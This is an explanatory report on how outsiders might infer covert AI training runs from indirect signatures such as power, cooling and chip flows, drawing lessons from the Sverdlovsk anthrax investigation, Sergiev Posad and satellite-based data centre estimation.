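# Inferring covert AI training from indirect evidence, and what bioweapons investigations teach about it

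## What a covert training run is, and why bioweapons are the comparison

A covert training run is a large AI training run whose operator hides it from people who are entitled to know about it or are trying to find out. Outsiders cannot watch the computation itself, but they can look for the traces it leaves, such as new buildings, power lines, chip purchases and job advertisements. Arms-control specialists call these traces signatures. AI governance has only recently faced the problem of inferring a hidden activity from signatures, which investigators of biological weapons have long dealt with. Governments and independent scientists tried for decades to establish which states had secret biological weapons programmes, mostly from circumstantial evidence, and they got some cases right and others disastrously wrong.

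### What a large training run consists of

The model behind a system such as ChatGPT or Claude is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and training is the process that sets them. The developer starts with random weights, feeds the model text and other data, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error, repeating these steps a very large number of times. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the run, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training compute of that year's most powerful systems at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, a one followed by twenty-five zeros.

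Developers spread this arithmetic over thousands of specialised chips wired together to work on one job. Analysts usually convert other chips into H100-equivalents, based on the Nvidia H100, which is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the numerical precision common in training. Real clusters run well below their rated speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at a third of its rated speed would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations a day and pass 10²⁶ in five weeks.

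The imaginary cluster would also need a great deal of electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s, or a kilowatt per chip, so the cluster would draw about 100 megawatts continuously. Nearly all of that would leave the building as heat, so the cluster would need a data centre with a cooling plant and often its own substation. It would also need people. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), lists AI researchers, data centre operators, heating and cooling technicians and hardware vendors among those involved in such a site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls AI development "large-scale" when it uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, which is a fair working definition of what someone might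 want to hide.

The boundaries of a training run are less clear than this suggests. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), written from inside Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes two main stages of training. The model learns to predict text in pretraining, then learns to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* puts pretraining at 90 to 99% of all training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers have since moved much of the effort into later stages and side activities, such as using one model to generate training data for another. A rule that limits training compute has to specify which of these activities count, and an outsider who estimates the compute for one stage has not estimated the total.

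The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months over the past decade. But according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took considerably less.

### An undeclared facility and an undeclared use

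An AI developer may hide the facility itself, which could be a data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips under one owner. It may also hide what a known facility is used for. For example, a company could openly run an enormous data centre and train a model there without telling anyone.

Almost everyone who writes on the subject makes this distinction. Wasil and colleagues distinguish unauthorised data centres from unauthorised training runs. Baker and colleagues ask whether known data centres can account for all their computing and, separately, whether there are any unknown data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check a ban on certain research, and separates those aimed at covert projects from those that check how declared chips are used.

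The distinction matters because evidence for one is often useless for the other. Satellite images may reveal a building, but Baker and colleagues note that locating a data centre is far from determining what it is doing. The same chips can train models or run finished ones for customers (inference), and the building looks the same from above either way. Inspectors generally need access to the inside to check how a data centre is used. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a scheme in which an inspecting party records a tamper-evident digest of all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and the operator must later show that the workloads it declared would have produced that traffic. The scheme does not help find clusters that inspectors don't know about, which the paper treats as out of scope.

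Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, add a third problem, which is keeping new chips from being diverted between the factory and a monitored site. They sorted the measures in eight proposed agreements and found that most of the attention went to facilities already under supervision, and less to new chips or to finding hidden capacity. This imbalance is a concern because an operator who means to cheat will choose the route least likely to be discovered, so, as Baker and colleagues point out, a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part.

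Hidden use is also harder to call a violation, because companies rarely publish what their clusters are doing at any moment. Anthropic, introducing its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, concedes that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI laboratories. Much of this secrecy is ordinary business confidentiality.

### Who would be looking

The most obvious party to look for covert training is a government that has signed an agreement limiting AI training and wants to know whether the others are keeping it. As of early December 2026 no such international agreement is in force, though researchers and campaigners have drafted several. The nearest thing is a series of talks between the United States and China. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according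 to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither step restricts anyone's training. At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Presidents Trump and Xi reportedly agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Five days later, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by American, Chinese and other researchers, still treated verified commitments between the two countries as something to prepare for.

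So the word "undeclared", which implies a duty to report, now has little meaning internationally. It has some meaning within particular jurisdictions. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that the EU, the United States and China have all adopted rules or initiatives under which developers report on their own systems.

Others are already looking. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and the officials who enforce those controls want to know where the chips ended up, regardless of what they are used for. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) listed AI chips and export controls among the matters the November summit left open. Rival states want to know how far ahead the other side is, and they don't need a treaty to start looking. The laboratories may join them. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed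 that developers each adopt common limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan's article is a reply to him. A developer that held back on those terms would have good reason to wonder whether its competitors were doing the same.

### The published list of methods

The early statement of how one might check is by Wasil and colleagues, who sorted ten methods by how much help each needs from the party under suspicion:

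- National technical means, which a state can use by itself: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.
- Methods that need access to the suspect's territory: inspections of data centres, of chip factories and of AI developers.
- Methods that need agreed rules about hardware: chips that report their location, and chips that report a forbidden use.

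Arms controllers usually reserve "national technical means" for satellites and other sensors, so the first group stretches the term. A year later, Baker and colleagues organised the field by source of evidence. They describe six largely independent layers: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, once fully built, should be able to catch any kind of cheating, so that cheating can still be caught if other layers fail.

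Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, while Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement, less robust than any of their six layers. Part of the reason is that Baker and colleagues have the harder task of satisfying a treaty partner about which models, data and code a state has used, which photographs can't show. But by their own account, the chip and sensor layers will remain open to circumvention until engineers make substantial progress, and all of them need a cooperative host. An outsider with no access and no treaty is left with roughly the first group on Wasil and colleagues' list, together with whatever an intelligence service can learn.

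### The Biological Weapons Convention

Outsiders have worked under those conditions longest in the field of biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975, was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. Its members agree not to develop, produce, acquire or stockpile biological weapons. The treaty has no inspectors. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), it has review conferences every five years, a support unit of three people, and, since 1987, annual reports in which members describe their own laboratories, biodefence work, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks. Nobody has the authority to check those reports.

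Governments did try to add verification measures. A group of experts began studying them in 1991, and ten years later the United States rejected the resulting protocol. It objected that inspections might expose companies' proprietary information and would still miss cheats, who could, in the words of the American ambassador, "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". Both objections make sense if the lawful industry is large and a weapons programme can look just like a small part of it.

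Covert bioweapons programmes are hard to detect because biology is dual-use. Permitted and prohibited work use much the same equipment, so a weapons plant can pass for a vaccine plant. The sites can be small, and because organisms multiply, an inventory taken today is little guide to next month's stock. Above all, investigators had to rely on inference because they had no verified baseline of what each country possessed. The Soviet Union, a depositary of the Biological Weapons Convention, ran a very large covert programme whose extent Western governments grasped only when its scientists defected.

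Inference produced a mixed record. The introduction to *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative essay collection, by Nathan Paxton and Jaime Yassif, reports a peer-reviewed study of the 44 states suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915. Of these, 23 had a programme or probably did, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one. About two in five suspicions were therefore probably wrong. The figure needs care, because a "suspicion" here can be anything from a rumour to a formal charge, and because the study's verdicts rest on the same kind of incomplete evidence. Even so, the base rate, meaning the share of suspected states that had a programme, is sobering.

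### Where the comparison fits and where it strains

Nuclear verification is a useful contrast. States declare their nuclear material and facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and inspectors check that the declarations are correct and then that they are complete. Inspectors can check correctness through material accounting, comparing what a plant received and produced with what they can locate and looking into any gap. Completeness is harder to check, even for nuclear programs. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and the agency's inspectors investigated afterward.

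AI falls between nuclear and biological weapons, and its hardware is on the nuclear side. Baker and colleagues compared the resources that go into AI by how specialised they are and how much physical space they take up, and found high-end chips the best suited to accounting. Electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms fit on a disk. The chips also have very few suppliers. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten add that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need, and one, ASML, makes the essential lithography machines. Biology has no such bottleneck, and nobody has ever been able to count the world's means of making biological weapons.

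The computing itself is closer to biology. In both fields, unlawful work looks from the outside like many kinds of lawful work, and the finished product is tiny, either a file of weights or a vial. In his contribution to *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, the political scientist Tristan Volpe uses the phrase "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used in the civilian economy and whose military uses are hard to tell from civilian ones. He finds that verified cooperation rarely works for these technologies. Volpe puts biotechnology in the dead zone, and by the same two criteria large-scale computing seems to belong nearby.

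The analogy is weaker in other respects. A biological weapons programme is illegal for every member of the Convention, so concealment is itself suspicious, whereas AI developers have lawful reasons for secrecy. An escaped pathogen makes people ill, sometimes close to where it came from, but a training run has no equivalent accident that would reveal it. Under the Convention, the same culture can be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends. A limit on training compute would instead be a number, so an investigator could in principle establish a breach without determining intent, though applying the limit would take a good deal of interpretation because the boundaries of a training run shift.

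How long AI training still partly resembles a nuclear programme depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs. As that amount falls, Koopmanschap and Barten expect control over new chips to hold up reasonably well and the search for hidden capacity to fail first, since smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, took Kaplan's figure as bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because unmonitored clusters might already be large enough to matter. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's Claude models, so the largest may have used more compute. Either way, the less compute a frontier model takes, the more the search for a covert run resembles the search for a covert bioweapons laboratory.

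Few works explicitly compare the two fields. *Governing dual-use technologies* compares the purpose, powers, governance and breaches of the Biological Weapons Convention with those of the nuclear agency, the START treaties on strategic arms, the chemical weapons inspectorate and an export-control arrangement. Its lesson for treaty design is that the lack of verification let the Soviet violation go unnoticed, and that AI agreements will need verification that works. Historians of biological weapons have covered how investigators reasoned from scraps of evidence and why some reasoned badly, but few of them had AI in mind, while Baker and colleagues started from the nuclear agency's framework. Most of the parallels between the two fields are therefore inferences drawn from reading two separate literatures side by side, and no one has yet tested them on a real covert run.

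## The Sverdlovsk outbreak: reconstructing a hidden programme from its accident

In April and May 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people now called Yekaterinburg. Anthrax is a bacterial disease of grazing animals. People occasionally catch it through the skin or from infected meat, and very rarely by breathing in spores, the dormant form of the bacterium. A military microbiology facility, Compound 19, stood in the south of the city. If the victims had eaten infected meat, the deaths were a public health failure, but if they had breathed in spores from the compound, the Soviet military had been working with anthrax there four years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force and would have to explain why. Outsiders took fifteen years to establish the cause, and for most of that time they could not enter the city.

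### Rumours from émigrés

*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, traces the first rumours in the West to October 1979, when a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt ran a brief item about a germ accident with thousands of deaths. That month the CIA also had an émigré's account of 40 to 60 deaths at a biological warfare institute in Sverdlovsk. Its analysts noted that the city had a suspect installation and that anthrax was possible, but judged the evidence insufficient. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, had reports of a military quarantine as well and reached the same conclusion.

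Early in 1980 the Frankfurt newspaper published a fuller account, which described an explosion at a secret installation in April 1979 and about a thousand deaths. American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted communications from that spring. They changed their minds after finding roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister. They had held this evidence for months, but had needed a rumour to know which city and which weeks to examine.

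By March 1980 the interagency Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee had attributed the outbreak, "probably pulmonary anthrax", to an accident at the military facility. In its *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, the committee reasoned that the number of victims implied more of the agent than any peaceful purpose required. It considered other explanations, including a botched vaccine programme, but found that none fitted, and concluded that there was a "high probability" of an active weapons programme at the site. The State Department accepted that the accident involved biological warfare stocks, but did not think the evidence showed current production.

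The committee was right about the disease, the month and the place, but much of the surrounding detail was wrong. Nobody has substantiated an explosion, and reported death tolls ran as high as 2,000. Other informants described a gas explosion or an accident at a chemical factory. The analysts added an error of their own because they believed that inhaled anthrax kills soon after exposure. Deaths had continued for nearly two months, so to keep their theory they proposed that people who breathed in spores died first, followed by people who ate meat from contaminated cattle. This mistaken explanation later gave critics a reason to doubt the whole theory.

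### The tainted-meat explanation

The Soviet government replied that the victims had eaten infected meat and that the American charge was propaganda. The reply was plausible. Anthrax had been present among animals in the region since before the 1917 revolution. In 1979, local authorities put up posters warning against uninspected meat, and confiscated and burned such meat at checkpoints on the roads from the south. Veterinarians reported dead livestock before doctors reported dead people. A stock of bad meat, eaten over several weeks, would also explain a long outbreak without two waves.

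Soviet physicians presented the full version in the United States in 1988. According to *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994), they said that an outbreak among livestock south of the city began in late March and led to 96 human cases. Of these, 79 were intestinal, and 64 of those patients died. The other 17 patients had skin infections and survived. CIA analysts remained unconvinced, partly because the physicians had to explain why most of the victims were men. The physicians said that the male head of a household gets the largest portion of meat.

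Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-standing advocate of banning biological weapons, gave the Soviet account its most prominent hearing in the West. The CIA had asked him to examine its evidence in 1980, and he came away doubtful. The American theory held that some people had died from eating meat, but nobody could show him a case of intestinal anthrax, so he distrusted the sources, most of them second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak had noticed nothing unusual. American intelligence agencies were also accusing Soviet allies of spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that was later discredited, in part by investigations Meselson took part in.

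In 1986 Meselson told American officials that neither side had made its case, though the Soviet story "seemed to hang together". The writer of a State Department note on the meeting complained that he had not put "tough questions" to his Soviet hosts. In 1988 he called the meat explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, and the next year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. Meselson and colleagues later described their position at the time more guardedly. They said they had believed that the Soviet physicians' case was plausible but still needed autopsy and epidemiological evidence.

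He was wrong about the cause, and the intelligence agencies were right. But neither side knew where each victim had been in the days before falling ill, information that could have settled the matter.

### The field study of 1992 and 1993

Meselson began asking to visit Sverdlovsk in 1983, by his own account in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (1993), but he got in only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In February 1992 he told President Bush that an accident at a military installation had caused the outbreak, and in May a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted this. Yeltsin gave no details, and the head of his own disarmament committee publicly doubted that the military site was the source. Meselson's team of American and Russian scientists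 arrived in June 1992 for two weeks, and members returned in August 1993.

Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had carried out autopsies during the epidemic and preserved tissue from 42 victims. They re-examined it with two members of the visiting team to find out whether the victims had breathed the bacteria in or swallowed them. All 42 had bleeding in the lymph nodes of the chest, and only nine had it in the nodes of the gut. But 39 also had lesions in the stomach or intestines. The pathologists argued that the infection had spread there through the blood, while conceding that there was no good description of confirmed intestinal cases to compare against.

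Establishing who the victims were was harder, because the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. The team worked from what remained:

- An official list of 68 dead, with addresses, which the Russian government had drawn up from KGB records to compensate families.
- Interviews with relatives and friends of 43 people on that list, and with nine survivors or their families.
- Gravestones in the part of a cemetery set aside for anthrax victims, 61 of which bore names from the list.
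- The pathologists' notes, several hospital lists, and the full case histories of five survivors.

The team dropped three people whose tissue did not support the diagnosis and added one unidentified man. That left 77 cases, with 66 deaths and 11 survivors. The first patient fell ill on 4 April and the last on 15 May.

The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77 patients (not the same 66 who died). Nine of them lived and worked well away from the southern part of the city, where most of the cases were. Five of these nine had attended army reserve classes at Compound 32, a base next to Compound 19. A diary in one household confirmed that the classes began on the morning of Monday 2 April. The men went home each evening, so they had probably caught the disease in the daytime that week, at or near the base.

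The team then mapped where each of the 66 had probably been during the day that week. They placed workers at their workplaces, pensioners and people on holiday at home, and reservists at the base. Fifty-seven were in a narrow strip about 4 km long, which ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more worked elsewhere but lived inside the strip, which brought the count to 60. Counting those three by their homes was a little generous, but the pattern does not depend on them. Of the remaining six, three had jobs that might have taken them into the strip: a truck driver, a pipe layer and a telephone worker.

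Soviet publications and veterinary records showed anthrax among livestock that April in six villages beyond the city, all along the extension of the same strip. The furthest village, Abramovo, was 50 km from Compound 19 and lost seven sheep and a cow. The team interviewed the owners of six of the sheep.

The remaining evidence was the city airport's three-hourly wind records, held at a research centre in Colorado. The line of human and animal cases ran from north-northwest to south-southeast. Between the reservists' arrival and the first illness, the wind blew along that line only on Monday 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. Over the rest of the month, it came from the north-northwest in fewer than 2% of the airport's reports.

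A single day of exposure meant that the last victim to die had fallen ill about six weeks later, but the accepted estimate of the incubation period in people, based on very few cases, was two to six days. Meselson and colleagues pointed to old experiments in which monkeys developed the disease many weeks after exposure. One release could therefore explain the long run of deaths without a second wave, or the contaminated meat that had been part of both the American and Soviet theories.

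They did not settle why nobody under 24 appears among the cases even though the district had plenty of children. Older people may be more susceptible, or children may have been elsewhere when the cloud passed.

### Why the lines of evidence converged

Any one of these findings could have an innocent reading. Their weight comes from agreeing with each other when they had no common source. Probability theory expresses this through the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if one explanation is true than if its rival is. Starting from some initial odds between the two explanations, an investigator multiplies by the ratio for each new observation:

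odds afterwards = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

Three independent observations that each favour the compound by ten to one shift the odds a thousandfold. Observations are independent if, under either explanation, one does not make another more likely. If all three repeat the same rumour, they shift the odds only tenfold. Much of the early intelligence had this weakness. Many informants described an accident at the institute, but most were repeating what others in the city believed, so their number added little.

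The evidence in the 1994 study came from people who had no reason to coordinate. Weather observers logged the wind for aircraft, village veterinarians counted dead sheep, and families remembered where a father had worked. The KGB could seize hospital files, but it did not remove the gravestones, and it had no control over a weather archive in Colorado. By a rough calculation, if the wind had nothing to do with the outbreak, the chance of it blowing down the line of cases at some point in the roughly two days in which the team could have found a match would be perhaps a few per cent.

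Tainted meat should also have caused cases in households across the city, as it spread through markets and shared meals. Instead, the cases lined up with the wind and included men from distant districts whose common link was a class at an army base. People should have fallen ill where the animals did, but residents of Abramovo said that the village had no human cases. The Soviet account also required livestock to have fallen ill before people did. Some documents mentioned the forced slaughter of a sheep on 28 March and the death of another on 3 April, but the first animal deaths with a documented diagnosis of anthrax came on 5 April, a day after the first human illness.

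Critics in the Russian press argued that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused far more cases close to the compound. Meselson and colleagues answered that a cloud thins as it drifts but also widens, so the number of people it harms falls slowly with distance. They could not interview anyone inside Compound 19, although five of the dead on the official list had lived there. In 1998 a Russian general, Valentin Yevstigneyev, still insisted that no one on the base had fallen ill. He added that investigators had found four strains of the bacterium, too many for one accident, and that his own computer analysis suggested sabotage by someone trying to discredit the institute.

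Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, recovered most of the bacterium's genome from the preserved tissue of two victims. They found an ordinary Russian strain with no sign of genetic engineering, and no mixture of strains in either victim. An earlier test had already found these two samples unmixed, so the result does not settle what the other victims carried. *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue*, an earlier study, found the strain's family consistent with claims that the Soviet weapons strain came from a rodent caught in the 1950s. Neither result helps much to distinguish between the two explanations, because a natural strain could be expected from a sick sheep or from a laboratory that had collected its bacteria in the wild.

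Independence matters in the same way when investigating a covert training run. If a satellite photograph, a grid operator's records and a customs file all point to one site in one season, they deserve far more weight than three news articles that quote the same unnamed official, because each was produced independently.

### Scale, purpose and responsibility

On the day the study appeared, Meselson told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that it was "definitive proof". The study proved where the spores came from and when they were released, but it ends by noting that nobody had yet learned what Compound 19 was doing or what caused the release.

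The main dispute was over how much anthrax had escaped, because the amount bore on the compound's purpose. The Convention allows work on defences such as vaccines, which needs only small quantities, and officials at the compound said they had been developing a vaccine in 1979. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and just under a gram had escaped, while the DIA had estimated up to 10 kilograms. The estimates differ mostly because they assume different numbers of spores are needed to infect a person, which scientists knew only from conflicting animal experiments. Wampler and Blanton report that American weapons veterans "hooted" at the smaller figure. A small release fits a defensive laboratory, but it would also fit a weapons plant, since the amount that escapes from a building doesn't show how much the building holds.

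Insiders eventually provided details that investigators could not get from the map. According to Wampler and Blanton, people who had worked in the Soviet programme said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter on a vent, and Ken Alibek, a senior official who had defected, described production at Compound 19 as industrial. The programme turned out to be larger than even the Reagan administration had alleged. Evidence from the wind and gravestones could not show who had authorised it.

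### Sergiev Posad

The Sverdlovsk investigators had an accident to work from, but outsiders have only photographs of buildings at Sergiev Posad-6, a military site northeast of Moscow where Soviet scientists had studied smallpox and Ebola as weapons. The Washington Post article *Satellite images show major expansion at Russian site with secret bioweapons past* (Warrick and Ley, 2024) reported that construction had begun there a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites the Post's count of ten new buildings with more than 250,000 square feet of space and says their purpose is unclear. Experts who studied the images for the Post thought at least four of the buildings had the hallmarks of laboratories at the highest level of biological containment.

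Russia does not deny the construction. The Geopost reported that the head of the site told the Defence Ministry's newspaper that it belongs to the country's "biological defense system". The images show what kind of laboratory this is but almost nothing about its purpose, because work on an Ebola vaccine needs the same containment as work on an Ebola weapon. The Kyiv Independent's *Satellite images show expansion at Soviet-era bioweapons lab in Russia* and NTI's *Risky Business* both repeat the Post's findings, so all three accounts rest on the same set of photographs.

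Reporters have looked for other kinds of evidence at a second site. RFE/RL's *A Secluded Russian Island May Hold Bioweapons Secrets* (2026) links a closed research centre on an island in a reservoir to an institute already accused of weapons work. Its Russian-language counterpart, Radio Svoboda's *Биологи в военной форме* ("Biologists in Military Uniform"), identifies the centre's head as a military man. According to Euromaidan Press, Ukraine's military intelligence service alleges that President Putin ordered the centre's creation and that air-defence crews guard it. The service works for a country at war with Russia. A military biodefence centre would also have a military director and guards, so these details don't show that the centre works on weapons.

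The U.S. State Department, in *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), said that Russia was modernising Soviet-era facilities that "could support its present-day offensive program", a passage that The Washington Times (2025) quoted alongside the renovation at Sergiev Posad. The satellite images support the claim of modernisation, but the claim that an offensive programme exists needs other evidence, because a new laboratory would look the same from orbit whether or not there was such a programme.

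## Power, heat and buildings: what can be seen of AI data centres from outside

A large AI data centre is easier to recognise from above than a biological laboratory, because most of its power and cooling equipment stands in the open. The size of this equipment also roughly indicates how much computing the building can support. Photographs of Sergiev Posad gave analysts nothing comparable. By observing this equipment, outsiders have studied dozens of data centres whose owners publish little about them, though most of these sites had already been announced or reported.

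### What stands around the building

The halls that hold the computers are large, flat-roofed and often white, like many warehouses, so analysts tell them apart by their surroundings. A warehouse has lorries and loading bays. For data centres, Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group compiles its public database of AI data centres, relies on a combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. The cooling equipment sits on the roof or beside the hall and looks like rows of boxes with fans on top. Cooling towers have a few very large fans, while air-cooled chillers (refrigeration units that blow the heat into the air) have many small ones. The generators, usually diesel, are plain boxes in a neat row along the wall. The substation, which lowers the voltage of the grid's electricity, is typically a grey lot full of steel frames and transformers.

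Some sites also generate their own power with gas turbines, which have round exhaust stacks. These visible features vary by country and company. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by a trained imagery analyst, warns that substations in hot, dry places such as the United Arab Emirates may be indoors. Epoch AI has also found indoor substations in China. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, though Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips run hotter.

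Koopmanschap and Barten use a rule of thumb of one kilowatt per chip, which is on the low side for a working site because the servers, network and cooling need electricity too. Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, has about 200,000 chips and an expected capacity of 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for its successor, Colossus 2, that work out at about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At those rates, 100,000 chips need 130 to 150 megawatts.

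An electricity company would notice a data centre because its load is high and flat around the clock, whereas most commercial buildings use much less power at night. Koopmanschap and Barten treat utility records as a separate source of evidence, useful for narrowing down the sites that photographs suggest. However, an outsider needs the utility's cooperation to read them. Permit documents are often easier to get. A data centre normally needs an air-quality permit because its diesel generators pollute, and the application may list every generator with its capacity, sometimes with blueprints attached. Many American local governments put these documents online.

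### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment. The group collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends strongly on features visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. Its analysts count the units in a sharp satellite image and then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

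total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computing equipment uses. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these figures, the model predicts a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to about 212 megawatts under standard industry conversions.

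Few sites can be checked this well. Estimates based on manufacturers' specifications can be too high or too low by a factor of two. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, its model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that estimate. However, Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those same comparisons, so it will probably be less accurate on new sites. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

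Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI's analysts applied their cooling-tower formula to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The "towers" were actually air-cooled condensers. The analysts caught the mistake because the estimate was absurd, but they might have missed a smaller error.

Epoch AI looks for several sources on the same site. It has six for the buildings of OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, including the cooling model, chip numbers and direct reports of power capacity. The six give figures from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

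Epoch AI's database opened with 13 American sites, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and now has 96. In November 2025 it covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide, a figure quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026 the estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. The 96 sites have a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI notes that cooling and other overheads bring the total to 19.6 gigawatts, well above New York City's peak demand.

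Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, looks first for the largest, and covers the United States better than anywhere else, so the other 54% should not be read as hidden. But it acknowledges that some sites are too obscure to appear in news reports or existing databases, and that many data centres under 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing capacity.

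The analysts usually turn to images only after a company announces a site, a newspaper mentions a county or somebody posts on social media. They came closest to searching from scratch in Madison County, Mississippi. They had read that Amazon was building somewhere in the county, so they looked for freshly cleared land and recognised a building design they had seen at an Amazon site in Indiana. They also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for a Meta building in an Ohio business park.

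### A press release and a building site in Ajman

In October 2024, Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it was building the region's largest data centre in the emirate of Ajman, with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. For the Federation of American Scientists study, the analyst checked Khazna's announcements about its progress against free and archived images of the site from May 2024 to November 2025.

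Images support Khazna's first announcement but not its second. Khazna said on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth. On 21 April 2025 it said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken on 3 April shows unfinished foundations. What look like steel supports were only nearing completion in late August, when part of the foundation was still exposed. The analyst allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The schedule also slipped. Khazna first promised to be operating by the third quarter of 2025, then said in April 2025 that it would finish an initial phase in December 2026. Data centres usually take 18 to 30 months to build, so the original date was ambitious.

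The images cost almost nothing and were good enough to contradict a specific public claim. But Khazna's error was to exaggerate, and someone hiding a project would be unlikely to announce it. The earliest image, from May 2024, is closer to the case of a hidden project. Five months before the announcement, the site consisted of two fenced yards and some white storage units. Anyone could have photographed it, but nothing connected it with a data centre.

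### Thirty-five turbines in Memphis

xAI opened Colossus in South Memphis, Tennessee, in June 2024. The site needed more electricity than the local grid could deliver at first, so the company brought in gas turbines. In January 2025 it applied for a permit to run 15 of them around the clock, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by a legal group that worked with local campaigners.

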